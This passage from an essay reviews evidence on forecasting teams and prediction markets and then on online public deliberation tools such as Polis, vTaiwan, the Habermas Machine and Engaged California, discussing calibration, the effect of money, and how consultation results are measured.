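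### Talk and talent

After the first year, the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, five from each experimental condition, and put these 60 people in five teams of 12. It called them superforecasters. Their scores did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the forecasters had merely been lucky. Their error was about a third lower than that of ordinary trained teams.

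That gap has several causes. The superforecasters were better to begin with, they had better colleagues, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) separates the effect of the team from that of individual skill by comparing people just above and just below the cut-off for promotion. These two groups were almost equally skilled, so any jump in the following year's accuracy at the cut-off should come from being invited to join a team. The jump was 0.265 standard deviations. This estimate includes people who declined the invitation, so the benefit to those who joined was probably larger.

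So talent doesn't explain the whole jump, but we can't credit the rest to conversation alone, because the invitation also brought a flattering title, able colleagues whose forecasts were worth copying, and training that some of the others lacked. The main experiment assigned people at random, so it is better evidence that talk helps ordinary forecasters. However, in the data that Horowitz and colleagues used, ordinary teams did only slightly better than individuals. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which one group of top forecasters can see each other's forecasts and another group can also talk.

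Horowitz and colleagues also read what the teams wrote. Members of top teams gave longer explanations and kept writing after their first comment. The busiest member of a top team typically posted three to six times as often as the average member. In other teams, the busiest member posted at least eight times as often on around half of the questions. Teams were more accurate when a larger share of their members commented, though the benefit levelled off at about 40%.

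Software then sorted the comments into 45 topics. In top teams, forecasts were more accurate when forecasters explained them by both engaging with teammates' research and adding some analysis of their own. One forecaster, for example, posted a rough calculation of how far a price might drift in the remaining time and asked the others to criticise it. Merely following teammates was not associated with greater accuracy. These are correlations, one of them only marginally significant, and keen forecasters probably both write more and forecast better. Requiring everybody to comment might therefore increase the number of comments without improving the forecasts.

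### How a bet becomes a probability

A prediction market usually sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose Ann thinks the event has a 70% chance and Ben thinks 55%. Ann expects to gain by buying below 70 cents, and Ben expects to gain by selling above 55 cents. If they trade at 60 cents, the market's forecast is 60%. If news then makes the event 80% likely, whoever sees it first can profit by buying every contract on offer for less than 80 cents, which pushes the price up.

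The price can differ from the traders' average belief. Imagine 100 traders with $100 each, of whom 60 believe the chance is 70% and 40 believe it is 20%. Their average belief is 50%. At a price of 60 cents, the first group can afford 10,000 "yes" contracts, and the second group can afford 10,000 "no" contracts at 40 cents each. The two sides match, so the price settles at 60 cents, which implies a 60% chance. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) cites the economist Charles Manski for a general version of this point. Traders with more money also move the price more, whether or not they know more.

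In a quiet market, there may be nobody to trade with, so some platforms take the other side of trades themselves, at a price set by a formula. In a common version, the price of "yes" is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d* ÷ *b*)), where *d* is the number of "yes" contracts sold minus the number of "no" contracts, and *b* is a number the organiser chooses. With *b* = 100, the price starts at 50 cents and reaches 70 cents once people have bought 85 more "yes" contracts than "no" contracts. The organiser pays for the forecast through any trading losses, which can be at most *b* × ln 2 dollars, here about $69.

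Index contracts, which Collins describes in *Prediction markets*, suit questions about quantities, such as a candidate's share of the vote. They pay more the higher the number turns out to be, and their price estimates its mean.

### Markets against polls

In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly, the organiser scores them, and a formula combines their answers. Economists had good reasons to expect markets to be more accurate than polls, since markets give more weight to people confident enough to bet, and people who are often wrong lose money.

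*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared markets with polls in the same tournament, randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to one or the other and using 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then adjusted the result for its usual errors. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions. Early market prices may be poor because traders who are right about a distant event can wait months for their profit, but the experiment didn't test this.

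According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the study left out the superforecasters, so they can't explain the result. Team polls also beat polls of people working alone when both used the statistical formulas. This fills the gap in the first experiment by linking discussion to a better pooled forecast as well as to better-informed members.

Other comparisons had similar results. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (*Are markets more accurate than polls?*, 2019) asked the same people to trade and to state their beliefs, and the combined beliefs were at least as accurate as the market prices. In laboratory experiments, Healy (*Prediction markets*, 2010) found that a repeated Delphi-style poll beat a market when there were few traders and the information was complicated. Most online communities resemble that setting more than a national election,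 so an organiser with 30 members and a spreadsheet should probably run a poll. A market makes more sense when the organiser doesn't know who is well informed and has no past scores to judge by.

Penn Today reports that superforecasters' combined forecasts beat those of the US intelligence community by about 30%. IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters* argues that in a fair comparison their advantage was 10%, which is too small to rule out chance. Matching professional analysts would be a smaller achievement than beating them, but still impressive for volunteers working from public information.

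### The record on a million questions

Public forecasting platforms now have far larger records than tournaments, which last a few years and cover a few hundred questions. In a PNAS paper published in October 2026, Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from four of these platforms. People trade with real money on Polymarket and Kalshi and with play money on Manifold, while Metaculus members submit probabilities.

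Overall, the forecasts were very well calibrated. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint, reports in its abstract that the pattern held across platforms and many subjects, over periods from hours to years. It suggests that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". Tabarrok (2026) quotes the abstract in full in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

The platforms made consistent errors in some of the subjects that matter most. They overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections, according to a Russian-language report, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). The report adds that calibration was already good a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Later forecasts were more accurate mainly because people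 got better at telling which events would happen.

That ability is what calibration leaves out, as Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, complained within days of the paper's publication. The Brier score (in the version that runs from 0 to 1) splits into parts that show the difference:

*Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty*

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Resolution measures how far the outcomes in each group of similar forecasts differ from the overall rate. Suppose half of all events happen. Someone who always says 50% has no calibration error and no resolution, and scores 0.25. Someone who says 80% for half the events and 20% for the rest, and is right about both rates, also has no calibration error, but their resolution of 0.09 lowers their score to 0.16. Mellers and colleagues found that much of the superforecasters'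 advantage came from resolution.

By Decker's measurements, the markets have resolution. They consistently beat the other forecasts Decker tried, including a University of Uppsala model of combat deaths, except for sports betting odds, which also come from markets.

### When a price of 70 cents doesn't mean 70%

A platform's average accuracy can hide poor forecasts on particular topics. Le analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, two-thirds of the trades were on sport and only 3% of the contracts were on politics, so its political forecasts could be badly wrong without much effect on its average.

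Le measured calibration by fitting a line to the log-odds:

*log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price*

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, prices can be read as probabilities. If *b* is greater than 1, prices are too close to 50%, so favourites are underpriced and outsiders are overpriced. If *b* is less than 1, prices are too extreme.

| Subject on Kalshi | *b*, 12–24 hours before closing | *b*, a week to a month before | *b*, more than a month before |
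|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sport | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

With a *b* of 1.83, a political contract priced at 70 cents has about an 83% chance of paying out. Political prices were too close to 50 cents on Polymarket as well. On Kalshi, prices in large political trades were even closer to 50 cents, which is the opposite of what we would expect if big traders knew more. That pattern was not reliable on Polymarket. Le estimates that around half of the variation in *b* is statistical noise, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure.

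Weather markets have the opposite bias when little time is left. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied bets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the hottest part of the day, bets priced at 75 to 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Simulated bets against these favourites in July 2026 returned about 51% after fees, but there were only 184 of them, so the true return could have been close to zero. The calculation also left out some trading costs.

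Anyone who reads the prices can correct for these known biases. The correction has to come from prices on the same subject, at a similar time before the event. Applying the political correction to a same-day weather forecast would make the forecast less accurate.

### Events without a fixed date

Many forecasting questions ask whether an event will happen before a deadline, such as whether a minister will resign before the end of the year. These questions close as soon as the event happens and otherwise stay open until the deadline. This difference in closing time can distort both forecasters' scores and measurements of their calibration.

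In the Good Judgment Project, as Horowitz and colleagues explain, each forecaster got a score for every day a question was open, and the project then averaged these over the days it had been open. Consider a question that lasts at most two weeks. The minister has a 20% chance of resigning at the end of the first week and a 20% chance of resigning at the end of the second, so the honest forecast in the first week is 40%. If the minister goes early, the first week's forecast makes up the whole score. Otherwise it makes up only half. "Yes" outcomes therefore count for more, and the forecast that minimises the expected penalty is 50%:

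*(0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × ½) ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½) = 0.5*

The remedy is to divide by the question's scheduled length and give everyone a perfect score for each day after the event. All the project's experimental groups worked under the same rule, so the flaw is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

Measuring calibration backwards from the closing date causes a similar problem. For example, 1,000 year-long questions might each ask about an event that has a 20% chance of happening at the end of each quarter, if it hasn't happened already. A perfect forecaster gives each event a 59% chance at the start of the year, and gives those that still haven't happened a 20% chance at the start of the last quarter. After the first quarter, 200 questions close because the event happened, and their forecast three months before closing was 59%. If we measure calibration using the forecasts from three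 months before each question closed, events with a 59% forecast seem to happen every time, and the perfect forecaster looks far too cautious.

Le counts time back from when a contract closed, so this effect could account for some of the apparent caution in political markets. It would apply to resignations and ceasefires but not to elections, which have fixed dates. An analyst can avoid the problem by using the forecasts that stood on a date fixed in advance, and by waiting for every question's deadline before calculating anything, since most "before 2030" questions already resolved in 2027 will be ones where the event happened.

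### Does the money matter?

In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) rejects a common defence of real-money markets, that traders are accurate because mistakes cost them money. Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, a play-money market that gave small prizes, and bet the economist Justin Wolfers a bottle of wine that it would match a real-money market. More than twenty years ago, they compared it with the real-money market TradeSports on more than 200 American football games and entered both in a contest with 1,947 individual forecasters. NewsFutures finished sixth and TradeSports eighth.

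That is good evidence that a play-money market can do as well as a real-money one. It's weaker evidence that money adds nothing, because players could look at TradeSports' prices or bookmakers' odds before they traded. The play-money prices may therefore have reflected information from people betting real money. Football also gets far more public analysis than most questions an organiser would want to ask.

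Servan-Schreiber's later results come from harder questions, four political upsets that included the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016. On these, Hypermind, a play-money market that he launched in 2014, beat the real-money markets PredictIt by 16% and Betfair by 17% on average. But four cases are very few, and Servan-Schreiber makes a living from this kind of market.

Decker tested whether extra money affects the accuracy of prices on Polymarket. Traders who win a bet put much of their winnings into other markets they already follow. Since winning a fairly priced bet is largely luck, some markets receive extra money by chance. This money did not change prices in the short run, so it did not affect their accuracy. Decker points out that the prospect of a large market might still persuade people to build better forecasting models, which this method can't detect.

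Money may also matter because it pays a small number of experts. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that about 3% of traders produce the market's accuracy, while the majority in effect fund it with their losses. If so, Polymarket's prices are accurate because a few well-informed people are rewarded for correcting everyone else. This differs from the wisdom of the crowd in Galton's ox-weight guessing contest, where the errors of ordinary visitors cancelled out.

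A poll that keeps score can also find informed people cheaply. Before COVID-19 appeared, Hypermind ran a poll on disease outbreaks for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, with about 500 public-health professionals and prizes totalling a few thousand dollars. Tara Kirk Sell, who led the project, told Congress that the crowd typically predicted outcomes correctly about three weeks ahead. For a community with regular members, I would start with scores, small prizes and a public ranking, and consider real stakes only if informed people stay away.

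### Insiders and manipulators

Real stakes also give people reasons to misbehave. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes insider trading as rampant and warns that it is exposing military secrets. An officer who bets on a planned raid makes the price more accurate, but also puts the raid at greater risk by hinting that it is coming. This counts as a success in calibration studies, which measure only whether the price was right.

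Other traders try to change the result. Servan-Schreiber lists manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among the recent scandals. Payouts can depend on a thermometer reading or a reporter's story, so anyone with enough money at stake has a motive to interfere. *Kalshi Is Set to Start Taking Bets on Drug Trials* (Gil, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Kalshi announced a pilot of markets on whether clinical trials would succeed and whether the US regulator would approve drugs. Kalshi argues that prices would reveal information that companies usually keep private. But many of the people most likely to know a trial's result early are bound by confidentiality, and some of them can affect how the trial runs.

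Organisers can avoid most of this by using small prizes. The remaining risk is greatest where members control the outcome. For example, employees who forecast whether their own project will finish on time can bet on a delay and then cause it.

### What forecasting adds to new ideas

All of this evidence concerns judgement. Whatever a forecasting platform contributes to new ideas has to come from what people write around the number.

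Forecasters' written reasons are one source of new ideas. A comment explaining how an event might come about can contain a mechanism or comparison that nobody else had thought of. The scoring rule affects whether forecasters share such ideas. Traders in a prediction market lose by revealing what they know before they buy, but gain by publicising it afterwards. Members of a forecasting team are scored together, so they gain by sharing straight away, but only with each other. Because the score depends only on the forecast, an original explanation earns nothing unless it makes the forecast more accurate. An organiser who wants ideas should judge the reasons separately from the forecasts.

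Writing questions takes more invention than answering them, since someone has to decide which future events the community would learn something from. It is also easy to write a bad question. In September 2011, IARPA's tournament asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass, which made the answer "yes". Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone. The wording covered a kind of event that surprised everyone and that provided little evidence about the risk of a naval war.

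Forecasting questions can also test ideas that a community already has. An organiser can ask for the chance of reaching a target if the community adopts plan A, and the chance if it adopts plan B. Only the question about the chosen plan can be scored, but forecasters don't know in advance which one that will be, so they have a reason to take both seriously. The two forecasts still don't show what each plan would cause. If a company builds a new factory only when demand is strong, forecasters will rightly expect higher sales if it builds, even if the factory does nothing to raise them.

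### Predicting a researcher's verdicts

Forecasters can also predict the results of research. Suppose a researcher has 200 claims to check and needs four hours for each. Checking them all would take 800 hours. Instead, ten forecasters could each spend ten minutes on every claim, predicting what the researcher would conclude. The researcher then checks 20 claims chosen at random, and the organiser scores the forecasters on those. Because the forecasters don't know which claims will be checked, they have to try equally hard on all 200. This takes 80 hours of research and about 333 hours of forecasting, and produces an estimate for every claim.

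In 2019, a small experiment tested this approach on Foretold, a forecasting site that Ozzie Gooen created. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher, assessed claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, and forecasters predicted her assessments. People from Van Nostrand's own intellectual circle had some success, while paid online workers did much worse. Because the experiment involved only one researcher and one book, it shows little more than that the method can work.

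The method applies a researcher's judgement to more material, which could help a community that has to sort thousands of suggestions, but it doesn't improve that judgement. If the researcher has a blind spot, the forecasters earn points for reproducing it, and they may benefit more from knowing the researcher well than from knowing the subject.

### When months of argument change little

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to see whether argument could narrow a deep disagreement. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, many of whom specialised in AI, nuclear war or pandemics. They estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100, first alone and then in teams, where they explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. Because the organisers could not score forecasts about 2100 for decades,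 they also rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts and for writing good explanations.

Months of argument barely changed either group's forecasts. By the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and the median expert put it at about 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

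This is consistent with the earlier results on teams. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project learned within months who had been right, and their teammates could adjust. Nothing that happened during the persuasion tournament could show that 1% was a better answer than 6%, so people could reject arguments that extinction was likely, or unlikely, without consequence.

In 2025, the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, and people who were more worried about extinction were no more or less accurate than the rest. Both the superforecasters and the experts had badly underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

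The experts were less wrong about AI, but a few results on short-term progress can't settle a dispute about 2100. The participants left a detailed written record of why they disagreed, which is the tournament's most useful contribution for anyone seeking new ideas about these risks. A community planning a similar debate could first ask each side to write questions that will resolve within a year or two and on which the sides expect different answers. If they can't find any, more discussion is unlikely to bring them together.

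## Running deliberation among thousands of citizens

Forecasters eventually find out who was right, but no event will settle how a city should regulate Uber or what a county should build over the next 25 years. Organisers of public consultations need other measures of success. A consultation might produce proposals that officials hadn't considered, bring usually opposed people to agreement, change participants' minds, or lead a government to adopt the public's recommendations. It can achieve any of these without the others, so each needs its own evidence. To show that a proposal is new, organisers have to check earlier plans. To show that discussion changed people's views, they need surveys before and after it, and a similar group that took the surveys without discussing anything. They can credit a consultation with a law only if the decision came afterwards and the government would probably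 not have acted otherwise.

High turnout does not prove any of this. In 2018 Aufstehen, a new left-wing movement in Germany, asked its early supporters online what it should stand for, and more than 33,000 people took part. Its best-known founder stepped back within months, and the movement never became a political force.

### How Polis looks for common ground

Aufstehen used a version of Polis, free software that many governments have also tried. As in the pairwise surveys of All Our Ideas, participants can add ideas while the voting is under way, but they judge one statement at a time:

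1. The organiser writes some opening statements, such as "Buses should run until midnight".
2. Participants see a statement and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's.
3. The software records the votes in a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each statement, using 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Many cells stay empty because few people see every statement.
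4. A statistical method compresses the matrix into a flat map on which people who voted alike are close together.
5. The software divides the people on the map into between two and five groups.
6. It then looks for statements that every group is likely to support.

Technologists call the result of the last step "group-informed consensus", which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defines as a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. Polis estimates the probability for each group separately and multiplies the results:

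*score = (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2) in group A × the same fraction in group B, and so on*

Suppose ten people vote on three statements about a town centre, and their votes split them into groups of seven and three.

| Statement | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the high street to cars | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 70% | 0.18 |
| Build another car park | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 30% | 0.09 |
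| Run buses until midnight | 4 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 60% | 0.33 |

Closing the street is the most popular idea, but everyone in group B opposes it. Later buses have less support overall but the highest score, because most people in each group want them.

This rule is useful to a government that wants a policy nobody will fight. But it gives a group of three as much weight as a group of seven, so a small group that votes together can defeat almost any proposal. It also favours statements that are hard to oppose. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) warns that a widely approved opinion may be something everyone takes for granted, with little bearing on the real dispute. A high score shows only that people in different groups agree, and they may have agreed before they took part.

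### What the software and the organiser decide

In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed the voting records of 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 voters. The typical participant's first visit lasted about four minutes, which is enough time to register some opinions but hardly enough to reconsider them. Fewer than one in ten participants visibly came back.

The number of groups depends partly on the software, though organisers and journalists often report it as a discovery about the public. Polis always looks for at least two groups, so it can't find that participants form a single united one. It also starts each calculation from the previous one, so the result depends on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right, but "the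 public is split into two camps" is a weak finding if a different calculation gives four. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that the standard method can put someone in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

Polis also chooses which statement each person sees next. Under its usual formula, if ten people have voted on each of two otherwise similar statements, one that all ten supported is 121 times as likely to appear as one that all ten opposed. An idea that starts badly may therefore never reach the people who would have liked it. (A programming error made the order random from March 2025 to July 2026.)

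Organisers have still more influence. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements and rejected about 45% of participants' statements across all the conversations, though the share was lower in most conversations. Rejected statements had drawn more passes than comparable ones but not significantly more disagreement, which suggests that many were unclear or off topic. Participants never learn whether an organiser rejected their statement, so they can't appeal.

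### vTaiwan and the argument over Uber

The best-known use of Polis began in Taiwan, where civic-minded programmers and a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai, set up a consultation process called vTaiwan after the mass protests of 2014. In 2015 they asked the public how to regulate Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. Participants first divided into supporters and opponents of Uber. As people kept writing statements they hoped would appeal to the other side, the discussion moved towards safety, insurance and the quality of service. One of the most widely supported statements was that the government should use the opportunity to make ordinary taxis as good as Uber.

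The organisers then put the points of agreement to Uber, taxi associations and officials at a meeting broadcast online. In 2016 the government created a new class of taxi that passengers could book by app and that didn't have to be yellow. In 2017, after the government raised the fines for unlicensed services, Uber left Taiwan for about two months and came back using licensed rental cars.

The consultation did well by several of the measures above. The rules that followed resembled its conclusions, and people on both sides supported the main points. It is less clear that the idea was new, since other governments were also working out how to license app-based taxis. Nobody knows what Taiwan's transport ministry would have done without the consultation.

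By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and its organisers said that about 80% had led to some government action. Its influence then faded. No law required ministries to bring it their questions or follow its conclusions, so it depended on sympathetic officials such as Tsai, who had left office in 2016. Volunteers did most of the work, and many grew tired of it. The government also put more effort into its own site, Join, where a petition with 5,000 signatures obliges the responsible ministry to reply. Volunteers have kept vTaiwan going, and *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes its consultation on AI regulation, in which an online Polis vote sorted people into five opinion groups and guided an in-person workshop.

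### An AI mediator

Polis selects from the statements people have written, whereas the Habermas Machine writes new ones. It is an AI system from Google DeepMind, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. A round on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 took about 15 minutes:

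1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the best ones.
4. The members rank the chosen drafts themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
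5. The system writes and ranks new drafts in light of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election in the third step contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six. They trained one member of each group as a mediator and promised that person a generous bonus for writing the preferred statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals. The machine's statements were also about 20% longer, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

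Views within groups also moved closer together. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. In a comparison group, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups came no closer to agreement. Students in the Zurich experiment, by contrast, moved towards each other's estimates merely by seeing them, perhaps because people hold political opinions more firmly than guesses about crime statistics. Views also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the private exchange through a go-between may matter more than the AI. The final survey came straight after the discussions, so it did not measure whether the changes lasted.

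Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and by the researchers' measure their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the system's first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the system didn't simply side with the majority. In a final trial, 200 people chosen to match the UK population discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. The organisers left out the fact-finding and expert testimony of a normal citizens' assembly.

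Critics object to the goal as well as the method. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández points out that someone has to decide what the system should maximise, what data to train it on and how to combine the rankings. These are political choices that look technical. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the participants never interact directly, and BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should enhance the human relationships in democratic participation.

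Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is a reasonable defence, but it makes a high approval rating harder to interpret. They also concede that the system doesn't check facts, so misinformed opinions can produce a misinformed statement. The experiments involved thousands of people, but no statement had to satisfy more than about five of them. Newer models can process a thousand opinions together, but researchers have yet to test whether a thousand people would recognise their views in the resulting statement.

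### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think if it had time to learn about a subject. Organisers survey a representative sample of people, send them balanced briefing papers, and have them discuss proposals in small groups and question experts. The organisers then repeat the survey. A control group answers the same surveys but doesn't take part, which shows how far opinions would have changed anyway, for instance because of the news.

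Software can moderate online polls of this kind. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes polls on antibiotic resistance in six countries, in which groups of eight to ten people talked by video. The software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members to speak and intervened if anyone was uncivil. The whole event took about ten hours over two days, roughly 150 times as long as a typical visit to a Polis conversation.

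In 2021 Fishkin and colleagues brought together 962 Americans on the same kind of platform to discuss climate and energy policy, with a control group of about 670. Participants' opinions changed by a statistically significant amount on 66 of 72 proposals, mostly towards doing more about climate change. With nearly a thousand people even a small shift can be significant, so the count doesn't show how far opinions moved.

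Comparison with the control group also doesn't show which part of the event changed participants' minds. An earlier experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, varied the order in which groups discussed two local issues, so that researchers could survey people who had discussed only one. Discussion changed opinions on sharing tax revenue between towns but had little effect on opinions about expanding the airport, which most residents had already argued about.

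Deliberative polls provide the best evidence that online discussion changes people's views, but they are a poor way to find new proposals because the organisers normally write the proposals beforehand. In California 100's *California Considers*, for example, participants considered 56 policies.

### A million votes in Kentucky

Warren County, Kentucky, whose largest city is Bowling Green, expects its population to grow quickly. In early 2025 the county asked anyone who lived, worked or spent time there what they wanted to see over the next 25 years. Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered* reports that 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes on Polis in 33 days. They submitted 3,940 unique ideas, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be?*. The average participant voted about 131 times, which covers only about 3% of the ideas.

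An AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Residents often agreed. The county's leader, Doug Gorman, told the Bowling Green Daily News that reusing the riverfront had over 80% support (*What Could BG Be?*). Residents also asked for better roads, more paths for walking and cycling, museums and festivals.

Few of these themes were new. In 2018, more than 2,000 people submitted over 600 statements to an earlier Polis conversation, the Bowling Green Civic Assembly. *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* found that they agreed about traffic, local development and community services. Some of the 3,940 ideas may well have been original, but a summary by topic hides them. If 200 people mention traffic and one suggests an unusual way to reduce it, the summary will list traffic as a concern and leave out the suggestion.

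The county let more than 100 "listening partners", including the city manager and the university president, decide what to do with the results, according to the WKU Herald. Volunteers then met monthly in eight groups to turn the results into recommendations, which Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (April 2026) brought together. Planners are also sorting the ideas for use in the county's 2027 comprehensive plan. This is more follow-up than most consultations get, but much remains to be done before a plan leads to a new road or museum. The clearest direct result so far is that Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, copied the exercise nationally.

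### Engaged California

California's state government first used its consultation programme, Engaged California, after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Survivors posted 1,289 comments, which experts and a generative AI tool turned into 19 policy options for survivors to discuss and vote on. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* reports 3,977 votes, an average of only 209 per option. The five most popular options became the action plan. Burying power lines had the most support, averaging 92%. The others were better water systems for firefighting, stronger emergency communications, help finding financial support and dedicated staff for building permits.

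These are sensible priorities, and survivors of both fires ranked the main ones similarly. But the officials' response shows how hard it is to trace a policy to a consultation. Its list of actions on power lines includes an order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in March 2025. *New online platform gives fire victims opportunity to have more say* (Suter, 2025) was still reporting the call for survivors to help write the plan in August. The vote can't have caused that order, though it may have strengthened the case for work already under way.

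Next the programme asked state employees how to make government more efficient, and 1,469 of more than 247,000 replied. In May 2026 it opened to everyone in the state, with a questionnaire about AI and work followed by small-group discussions, and more than 2,700 people took part. The resulting report came out on 13 October 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says that participants most wanted to hold AI companies responsible for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for its safe use. The state says the recommendations will "help guide policy decisions". The laws it mentions alongside them include SB 53, on transparency in advanced AI, which Newsom signed in 2025, before the consultation began.

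### A party that edits its manifesto in public

A political party can turn suggestions into policy more directly. When the AI engineer Takahiro Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, he let anyone propose changes to his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared code. His campaign accepted most of about 100 formal proposals. In 2025 he founded a national party, Team Mirai, which added an AI chatbot that helps people turn a complaint into a proposed amendment. The party won a seat in the upper house that July and 11 in the lower house in February 2026.

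Contributors can see whether the party adopted their wording, which Polis users usually can't. But a small party can't enact its manifesto alone, and its election results show that voters liked the party without showing whether the suggestions improved its policies.

### Testing the results against the criticisms

The most common criticism is that participants choose themselves. This is a much bigger problem for a county than for Team Mirai, since a party is entitled to listen to its supporters. Bowling Green's participants amounted to roughly 5% of Warren County's population, so an idea backed by 80% of them has the known support of only 4% of the county. Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, writes for a partner of the programme and is generally favourable, but still recommends paying participants, improving outreach and selecting some people at random.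 California's 2026 consultation planned to choose a discussion group that reflected the state's workforce. This can correct for differences in age or occupation, but if the members are drawn from people who signed up, they may still care more about AI than other workers do. Deliberative polls and the Habermas Machine's 200-person trial did better by recruiting representative samples, though people can still decline an invitation.

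Organisers also frame the question. Warren County's was admirably open, but it invited people to make wishes without saying what they would give up. Someone could support a museum, a railway and wider roads without choosing between them. In Los Angeles, each of the top five options had average support of at least 82%, so officials there also have little guidance on what to do if the money runs out. Weinberg judges from the pilot that short written exchanges are generally insufficient for complex trade-offs. One remedy is to attach a rough cost to each idea and give every participant a fixed budget to spend.

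Summaries can unintentionally lose ideas. California's Office of Data and Innovation describes an example in *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees*. The staff planned to have AI extract each proposed solution and count the most popular, but the 2,477 comments were too long and varied to match up, so they sorted them into 10 themes and 65 subthemes instead. Researchers built the categories by hand from a random sample, then used AI to label the rest. When a comment was hard to classify, the AI sometimes applied all 65 subthemes. The staff found these errors by checking the labels, and they published every labelled comment so that readers didn't have to rely on the themes.

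The rule for choosing highlights also matters. *Together, we'll build the BG of 2050* applies several selection rules to one Bowling Green poll, and those that favour popularity, representation or diversity highlight different voices. In a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), which Gelauff describes, people felt better represented by a summary chosen by a method from voting theory than by Polis's summary. An organiser worried about lost ideas can draw 100 original comments at random, ask someone who hasn't read the summary to mark the unusual proposals, and count how many of those the summary includes.

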